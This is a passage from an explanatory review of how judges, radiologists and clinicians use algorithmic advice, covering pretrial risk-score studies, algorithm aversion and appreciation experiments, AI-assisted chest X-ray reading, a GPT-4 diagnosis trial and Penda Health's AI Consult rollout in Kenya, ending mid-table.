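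The cutoff matters because the Dane County comparison counts needless cash bail as an error, and misconduct is uncommon. Only 5% of the defendants had a new arrest for violence. If preventing violence is the only aim, cash bail for 25 of every 100 defendants is therefore needless for at least 20 of them, and cash bail for 36 is needless for at least 31. On this measure a harsher decision-maker will almost always look worse, however well it ranks people by risk. The trial shows that the county's recommendations were too harsh for anyone who gives needless bail and missed misconduct similar weight, but not that the judge could rank defendants better than the algorithm.

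The result also depends on how much each error costs. Let *w* be the cost of one needless cash bail, measured in wrongful releases. The total cost of a set of decisions is then

wrongful releases + *w* × needless cash bails.

For new violent arrests, the judge clearly did better than the algorithm when *w*, the harm of a needless bail relative to a wrongful release, was at least 0.35. At that value, a wrongful release is roughly three times as bad as a needless bail. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better only when *w* was at least 1.63. At lower values the data did not show which did better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100. Someone who cares mainly about preventing misconduct could reasonably conclude that the trial favored neither.

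The studies also differ in what they counted. Angelova and colleagues combined missed court dates and new arrests in their main measure, and classed defendants by whether they actually went free. The Dane County study analysed each outcome separately and looked only at whether the judge required cash, so defendants who paid and went home counted the same as those who stayed in jail. It analysed the decisions as those of a single judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges varied so much that one judge, or the average of a few, could easily be better than the typical judge there.

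Cutoffs can differ even more between places that use the same tool. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 cases in a large southeastern county that had also adopted the Public Safety Assessment. Pretrial officers there recommended detention for 78% of defendants, but judges released 61%. Judges departed from the recommendation in 47% of cases, and about nine in ten of those departures were towards release. Judges there who overrode a recommendation were usually rejecting an unusually strict one, so it would be a mistake to apply the finding about the mid-Atlantic judges to this county.

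*Man and Machine*, Dyevre's (2026) review of risk assessment in criminal justice, separates two questions: whether an algorithm predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with an algorithm's help. An algorithm can predict better than a judge and still not help if the judge changes few decisions after seeing its score. Dyevre concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and the small change in Dane County fits this.

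### Judges who follow the advice more often

A third approach is to compare judges who usually follow the advice with judges who usually don't. In the 2024 RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues did this for recommendations to release defendants. They found that 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

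Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate, but reoffending rates did not differ between the defendants who appeared before the two groups. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the advice more. When judges departed from it, it was often because they penalised a defendant's criminal record or the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool did, as New York's judges also seemed to do.

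If the stricter judges had been jailing the people most likely to reoffend, their defendants should have reoffended less. Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern in their city, where misconduct among released defendants was no higher for lenient judges than for strict ones. Strictness did not seem to improve safety much in either study.

RAND's researchers conclude that if the judges who seldom follow the advice did so more often, more people could go free with no effect on public safety. This prediction assumes that those judges hear similar cases to the judges who follow the advice more often. The area a judge represents helped predict how often the judge followed the advice, so some of the gap between judges may come from differences between areas. The researchers could not explain half of the variation between judges with anything they observed about them.

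### Whether judges are pursuing other lawful aims

A defender of the judges could reply that predicting misconduct is only part of their job, and that a judge who predicts it less accurately than the algorithm may do better at another part.

The law on bail in the mid-Atlantic city gives little support to this reply, because judges there may consider facts about a defendant only where they bear on the risk of missing court or a new arrest. Judges may still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, and Angelova and colleagues tested this. If judges were accepting more missed court dates in order to prevent violence, they should have compared better with the algorithm when the researchers counted only new violent arrests. But 94% of them did worse than the algorithm on that measure, and 91% did worse when the researchers weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society.

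The judges don't seem to have given up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. Among white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, about two-thirds of the judges had a wider gap in release rates than the algorithm did. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps.

Mercy is harder to rule out. A judge may release a mother with a fairly high score because her children would lose their home if she were jailed. The researchers' measure counts that as poor prediction, even if the judge predicted the risk correctly and decided to accept it. To check for such aims, the researchers repeated the analysis for defendants grouped by race, age, schooling and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Favouring one of these groups is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the analysis would not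 detect compassion that depends on the details of a single case. The law in that city does not allow a judge to decide on those grounds, though many people would think better of a judge who did.

The reply is much stronger at sentencing, where the law lets a judge weigh several aims. A judge may give a young offender a shorter sentence because youth makes the offence less blameworthy, although young people are also more likely to reoffend. If the offender commits another crime, that does not show that the judge was mistaken. Angelova and colleagues say that this makes their approach difficult to apply to sentencing, and they cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia as an example. A Virginia judge who departs from a risk score may have predicted the risk less accurately than the algorithm, or may have accepted its prediction but given another aim more weight.

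## Forecasting experiments: avoiding algorithms after an error, and the opposite result

A judge who departs from a risk score may be weighing facts or aims that the score leaves out. Psychologists can rule out both explanations in a laboratory. They give people the same facts that an algorithm uses, pay them only for accuracy, and have them choose between its forecasts and a human's. Anyone who turns down the more accurate algorithm then earns less on average.

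Many people prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. But other experimenters have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe it came from an algorithm.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between human and algorithmic forecasts. Studies 1, 2 and 4 had 921 participants, who played admissions officers in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory. They read facts about real business school applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted the percentile each had reached among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. In Studies 3a and 3b, 1,446 people on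 Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers.

Study 1 shows how the experiments worked. The researchers first assigned participants at random to one of four groups:

- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, with the right answers.
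- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecast and the right answer each time.

Everyone then made ten official forecasts, with a $1 bonus for each one within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus for all ten. In Study 4, they chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's. In Study 2, everyone was in the model-and-human group, to check the result under different payment rules.

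The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the admissions task and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. Yet in all four studies that compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not, those who had seen it were less likely to choose it. Across the studies, most people who had seen it perform bet on the human.

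The model-and-human group had the best information, and 83% of its members had seen the model outperform the human. The group still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. The significance tests imply a gap of about 40 percentage points in Study 1 and about 13 to 24 points in the others, assuming that roughly half of the people compared chose the model. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the gap remained significant in three of the four studies.

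The gap was largest in Study 1, where the model was only a little more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average, against 27 for the participants, and would have earned them about $1.78 out of a possible $10, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. The gap was much smaller on the airline task, where the model made about half as much error as people did. The tasks also differed in participants and payment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people may care how large an algorithm's advantage is.

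### Whether a model pays more for the same mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their evidence is participants' ratings of their confidence from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 in the group that had seen the model perform. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model perform significantly lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

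The human errors people saw were larger than the model's, which strengthens the conclusion, because people lost more confidence in the model over smaller mistakes. But they also expected more of the model at the start. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were about 6 and 2. The group that had watched both estimated about 16 for the model and 9 for themselves, roughly half the control group's estimates. Some of the lost confidence in the model was therefore a correction of expectations that had been far too high, and on this measure people learned from their own mistakes as well.

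High expectations do not fully explain the avoidance, however. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, yet most favoured the human. Even among people in Study 3b who still thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

When asked to compare the model with people, participants thought that the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A person who expects an algorithm to keep repeating its errors has less reason to follow its advice again.

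### Letting people change the forecast a little

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. Participants predicted either high school students' scores on a maths test or airline rankings. The researchers told them the model's average error (17.5 percentiles for the test scores, 4.3 ranks for the airlines), and participants then chose whether to rely on the model or themselves. Some could not change the model's forecasts if they chose it, while others could change them within a limit.

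| Task | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores (laboratory) | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount) |
| Airline ranks (online) | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount) |
| Test scores (online) | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |

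People who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model nearly as often as those who could move it by 10, and on average they moved it by 1.3 percentiles. They seem to have wanted some say over the forecast without caring much how large that say was.

Participants who could adjust each forecast within a limit made smaller errors than those who faced the all-or-nothing choice, though on the airline task the difference was only marginally significant. More of them used the model, and the limits kept their forecasts close to the model's. Letting participants change ten forecasts by any amount worked less reliably. On the airline task, it led as many people to use the model but did not make them more accurate.

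In a further experiment, participants could not at first choose whether to use the model. They were randomly assigned to use its forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or use them freely. The unchanged model was the most accurate, and free use was significantly worse. Permission to adjust therefore helps mainly by persuading people to use a model that they would otherwise reject. It also made participants more willing to use the model again. After learning how they had done, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to rely on it entirely for the next round, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

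Applying this remedy in a hospital or court would be harder, because the participants in the experiments knew nothing that the model didn't know. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and others, which found that experts' large adjustments to algorithmic forecasts reduced error while their small ones did not help. A tight limit on adjustments would have blocked the useful ones. It would also take away much of a clinician's or judge's formal power to decide, so the recommendation would no longer be advice in the ordinary sense.

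### The opposite result

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far advice moves people, without asking them to choose a side. Each participant made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The measure is called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Someone who first guesses 40, hears advice of 60 and moves to 50 has a weight of advice of 10/20, or 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who fully adopts it scores 1.

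People usually give advice less weight than they should. Averaging one's own guess with that of one other randomly chosen person is generally the most accurate policy, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. In the 129 datasets covered by *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

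In the main experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and changed only how they described its source. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Half read that an algorithm had calculated it from other participants' estimates, and half read that it was the average estimate of other participants. Both descriptions were accurate.

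| What people estimated | Weight of advice when labelled as an algorithm's | Weight of advice when labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of ten songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In every case, people gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from a person, even when predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the algorithm 14 points less weight, but people had given it about 11 points more.

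People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely too little on algorithms. In another experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice combined 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person chosen at random. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. The most accurate weights would have been close to 1 for the algorithm and about 0.5 for the person, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

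### Why the two groups of researchers disagree

Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's control group, the closest comparison, also had no experience of the model and either preferred it or was indifferent, so the results are compatible. Logg and colleagues make the same point, and complain that other writers cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. They also cite older work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an "expert system" after seeing it err, so an observed error does not always cause aversion.

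Being told about an algorithm's errors may also make people less likely to choose it. On the airline task, 66% of Logg's participants chose the algorithm over their own judgment. Only 47% did so in Dietvorst's follow-up, where people first learned that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average. But Logg's participants were choosing for one forecast and Dietvorst's for twenty, so learning about the error may not explain the whole difference.

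An all-or-nothing choice does not produce aversion by itself, since Logg's participants faced one on the airline task and mostly chose the algorithm. Such a choice seems to matter more once people know that the model is imperfect, because they may be reluctant to commit to all its forecasts, including those they expect to be wrong.

People choose an algorithm more often over a stranger's judgment than over their own. Logg and colleagues randomly assigned participants in the airline task to one of these two choices, and 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, compared with 66% who chose it over themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but people were more confident in themselves (2.86) than in a stranger (2.53). Most of the difference therefore came from confidence in their own judgment rather than from distrust of the algorithm.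 Dietvorst's participants also bet on the model more often against a stranger than against themselves. Doctors and judges always compare the advice with their own judgment, so experiments that compare an algorithm with a human adviser will tend to overestimate how readily doctors and judges follow algorithms.

The effect of task type is harder to assess. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo and colleagues, 2019) is usually cited for the claim that people accept algorithms for objective tasks and resist them for subjective ones. Agile Brand Guide's *Algorithmic Aversion*, a marketing reference page, summarises the result as a possible preference for AI where a decision calls for numerical precision or logical reasoning. Logg's attraction experiment seems to contradict the claim, since attraction is highly subjective. But her participants were predicting a stranger's taste, and the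 algorithm was not deciding anything about the participants themselves. People may object less to an algorithm that deals with a personal subject than to one that decides their own case.

Uncertainty also seems to push people towards their own judgment. In experiments published in 2020, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people are more sensitive to the difference between a perfect forecast and a miss of 2 than to the difference between misses of 10 and 12, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst now works. Someone with this attitude may prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. The algorithm's average error is 4 and the person's is 5. But if the pain of an error grows with its square root, the algorithm causes 2 units of pain on average and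 the person about 1.6.

Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose their own forecasts more often as a task became less predictable, even when they knew that the algorithm did better on average. They cared more about the chance of a nearly perfect forecast, which they believed was higher with their own judgment. This explanation doesn't fit the 2015 studies, where participants thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, but many rejected it anyway. It may apply better to decisions where people expect the algorithm to be mediocre and hope to have a sudden insight themselves.

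### What the meta-analyses add

Several teams have tried to settle the dispute by pooling experiments. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, including those of Dietvorst, Logg and Castelo. They proposed that people prefer an algorithm only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and do not think the task requires attention to them as individuals. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan, where Lu works. Diagnosing skin cancer often doesn't meet the second, because patients want a doctor who understands their circumstances, even if the software is more accurate.

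The pooled results fit the proposal. People preferred the algorithm by 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held, and preferred the human by 0.50 otherwise. Coders rated each situation for capability and the need for personal attention, so the ratings reflect how outsiders saw the task rather than what the participants believed. The two conditions were also not randomly assigned across the 163 studies, so tasks that seem to need personal attention may differ from the others in many ways that also affect trust.

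The effect also varied widely between studies. In one version of the analysis, which split the ratings at the median, the average preference for algorithms where both conditions held was 0.20, but Qin and colleagues calculated that the true effect in 80% of similar studies would lie between −0.26 and 0.66. Many experiments would therefore still find aversion even in this most favourable setting. Qin and colleagues also tested whether the analytical or emotional character of a task could replace their two conditions as a predictor. None of the combinations they tried significantly predicted appreciation, which counts against the idea that people trust algorithms with logic and distrust them with feelings.

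Appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. When a hospital or court surveys its staff before buying a system, they may therefore speak well of advice that they later ignore. The gap may also partly explain why the research as a whole can look more favourable to algorithms than the override figures from real workplaces do.

Averages from other meta-analyses are closer to neutral. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a mild average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers. It attributes much of this aversion to the way researchers study it. The effect was smaller in more realistic experiments and had nearly vanished in the most recent ones, so results from 2015 may exaggerate how people respond now. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 results from more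 than 119,000 people and found that an AI system's capability and role both affect whether people accept it.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports an experiment in which several language models, instead of people, rated their trust in human and algorithmic forecasters. Every model rated the human higher, by 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 31 for Llama 3 70B, both released in 2024. The gap averaged 21 points for smaller models and 16 for larger ones. But in a separate prediction task, an agent built on a language model discounted human advice and penalised human errors more heavily than algorithmic ones. A model's stated trust may therefore be a poor guide to which advice it will use, much as it is with people. Since these models learned from human writing, their ratings may reproduce common opinions about algorithms, and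 they are not independent evidence of how a person would choose.

### From online volunteers to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were students or people doing small online tasks. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 professionals in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors, alongside 301 people from Mechanical Turk. Everyone estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, such as whether Britain would trigger its departure from the European Union before July 2017. They then received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, and could revise their answers.

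The online participants again gave the algorithm's advice more weight than advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the professionals were less accurate than the online participants when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this to the professionals' reluctance to use the algorithm's advice.

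It is clearer that the professionals were reluctant to use the advice than that their reluctance made them less accurate. The accuracy comparison rests on only three events, and the advice on one of them was bad. It gave a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong), that advice scored 1.55, while a forecaster who said 50% would have scored 0.5, so ignoring the advice was a good idea in that case. The professionals were also older than the online participants, and almost all of them were men, so expertise was not the only difference between the groups.

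Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a helpful formula and did worse as a result. They also cite a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which experienced attorneys gave advice about a verdict less weight than law students did.

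Professionals also work under most of the conditions that reduce reliance in the laboratory. They compare the algorithm with their own judgment, they have often seen it fail, and they deal with individuals whose circumstances seem to matter. A doctor who has dismissed a hundred irrelevant drug alerts has had far more experience of the software failing than Dietvorst's participants got from 15 forecasts. A bail judge's experience is more one-sided, because mistaken releases come to light but mistaken detentions don't.

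The size of the effect in the laboratory is a much poorer guide to behavior at work. Volunteers could lose a few dollars at most, and nobody could blame them for a bad forecast. More importantly, the experimenters made sure that the algorithm was better and that participants had no private information, so rejecting it was nearly always a mistake. The same distrust that lost Dietvorst's participants money would help a doctor dismiss irrelevant drug alerts. The laboratory studies explain why a competent person might reject good advice. Estimating the share of overrides that are mistakes requires studies of the work itself, such as Angelova's comparison of bail judges with an algorithm or experiments that show doctors AI diagnoses of known accuracy.

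## Doctors given AI diagnoses and warnings

Radiology is a good field for testing how professionals use accurate advice, because software can read some X-rays as well as radiologists can. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from real patients and varied what other information they could see.

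Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability that each of several conditions was present, using only the image. The clinical history, which radiologists normally have, included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

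The radiologists moved a slider to give their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a hazy or white patch in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. This panel had the clinical history, which made the comparison harder for the AI.

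### Better advice without better readings

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions cut the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

Open distrust doesn't explain this. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference either.

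The average is made up of two opposite effects. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction did better than those who hadn't when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worse when its probability was in the middle range. Extra information should not make someone who combines information correctly do worse on average, since they can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

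### Combining two opinions by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard for combining evidence, and it is simplest to state in odds. The odds of a condition are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. A radiologist who learns the AI's score should multiply her own odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the AI gives that score to patients with the condition than to patients without it:

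new odds = own odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The doctor needs the ratio for patients whose X-rays look the same to her as this patient's. Because she and the AI examine the same image, the AI's score partly reflects evidence she has already counted.

To describe how real radiologists depart from this rule, Agarwal and colleagues took logarithms and added two weights:

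log(new odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio).

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1, and a reader who ignores the AI has *b* = 0. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the reader gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to her own, which the researchers call automation neglect.

To estimate the weights, the researchers needed each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. Thirty-three radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group assessed each patient four times, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier predictions. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate how far each prediction should have moved a radiologist's opinion, given the opinion the radiologist held without it, and compared that with how far the opinion actually moved.

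In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so evidence from the AI that should have multiplied the odds by 16 multiplied them by only about 2. This version assumed that the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, as if it came from a separate test. In a version where they allowed for the overlap, *b* was 0.53, which means they still underweighted the AI's evidence, but by less. However, the second version wrongly predicted that the AI would help at every score, including the middle range where it did harm.

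### A worked case

A hypothetical example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose 20% of all patients have an airspace opacity. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 60% chance that the patient has one. The AI then estimates 40%.

Across all patients, a score of 40% is evidence of an opacity, because it is twice the usual rate. If the AI's probabilities are right on average, patients with an opacity get this score about 2.67 times as often as patients without one. But this patient is in the smaller group whose X-rays the radiologist would rate at 60%. When patients in this group do have an opacity, the AI usually scores their X-rays above 40%. Suppose that 20% of patients in the group with an opacity get a score of 40%, compared with 40% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so the score is evidence against an opacity.

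| What the radiologist does with the AI's score | New odds | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the evidence correctly | 0.75 | 43% |
| Uses the correct ratio but gives it a weight of 0.26 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Treats the AI as independent and gives it full weight | 4.00 | 80% |
| Treats the AI as independent, with the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88 | 1.84 | 65% |

If the radiologist only underweighted the AI, she would move from 60% towards the right answer of 43% but stop short, so she would still gain from using it. Treating the AI as independent of her own reading moves her in the wrong direction, making her surer of an opacity when she should be less sure. With both faults she ends at 65%. Underweighting limits the error here, because she would have reached 80% if she had given the AI full weight while still treating it as independent. Training her only to give the AI more weight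 would have made this reading worse.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that in 22.5% of readings, a radiologist who treated the AI as independent would move the wrong way, as in this example. In those readings, the AI's advice took radiologists about 4 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. In another 25%, treating the AI as independent would move them the right way without overshooting, and the advice brought them 9.5 points closer. In the remaining half, it would move them the right way but could overshoot, and they ended about 3 points further away. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average did not move.

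The estimates describe the radiologists' behaviour but do not explain it. A radiologist might update badly, or might reason correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. *b* also measures something different from the weight of advice in forecasting experiments, so the two cannot be compared directly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect, the underweighting of AI advice.

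### Working beside the software

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better to divide the cases between them and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity, assuming that each radiologist's reading costs $10 and varying the cost of a missed diagnosis. They found that few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should read about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction.

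That conclusion depends on the radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI. The calculation also considers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read no differently if they knew the AI had kept the easy cases.

Radiologists may also respond differently to AI after months of using it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

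The radiologists' agreement with the software rose over time, while judges in Kentucky and New York became less likely to agree with advice to release defendants. The radiologists may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have begun to check it less, as the drift thesis predicts. Agreement rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. Patient mortality did not change, and each radiologist's monthly volume of scans nearly doubled.

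### Doctors with GPT-4

Radiologists in Agarwal's experiment could not avoid seeing the AI's prediction, whereas a doctor using a chatbot has to ask for advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested how access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, affected doctors' diagnoses. Fifty doctors, 26 fully trained and 24 still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They were randomly assigned to use either GPT-4 and the usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

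*Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, sets out the results.

| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with the usual sources | 74% |
| Doctors with the usual sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After adjustment, doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than doctors with the usual sources, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors with the usual sources, though with a wide interval (2 to 30 points). Doctors with GPT-4 spent slightly less time on each case, 519 seconds against 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, but this could be chance.

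Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggested that some doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They also suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts, in which case some may never have seen the answer that GPT-4 gave when it worked alone, and so could not have rejected it. The trial did not test either explanation.

The written cases also favoured the software because they gave the doctor and the model the same facts, already collected and organised, as the forecasting tasks in the laboratory did. In a clinic, somebody has to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

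Some researchers treated the result as a design problem. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 customised to work through a diagnosis with a doctor, so that less depended on the doctor's skill at prompting. A clinic network in Kenya removed the prompting altogether.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult software uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit.

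Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an early version that gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and Penda found many cases in which they had not acted on advice that was correct and useful. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the model returns one of three colours:

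- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or leave.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A window interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning before continuing but may leave the decision as it is.

Penda tried to avoid warning clinicians too often or too late, two familiar faults of drug alerts. In early tests, red warnings appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the standard for those gaps. Penda had also intended to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier.

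From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the warnings it would have shown. The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

### Visits left in red

Penda tracked unresolved serious warnings with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the record was red. At the start, this rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings and judged them generally sound.

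A visit could end in red because the clinician had not seen the warning, had not read it, or had read it and disagreed. Some clinicians could not have acted in time, because the software slowed down when many people used it at once or because they filled in records after the patient had collected the medicines. Penda rewrote the code so that responses took less than three seconds on average. From March it also appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and sent every clinician their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. Many were surprised by their rank.

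The rate in the AI group then fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the warnings. The faster software and the coaching were introduced close together, so their effects cannot be separated. Not all clinicians responded. The rate fell to zero among the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates, but rose again towards the end among those with the highest.

Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the first response on some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. If nearly all the visits that ended in red had also begun in red, clinicians with AI Consult initially resolved the red warnings in only 10% to 20% of the visits that began with one, and in about 40% by the end, after the coaching.

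Some of those warnings did not warrant action. In the study, 108 physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error, by the colour of the model's last response.

| Last response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
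| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

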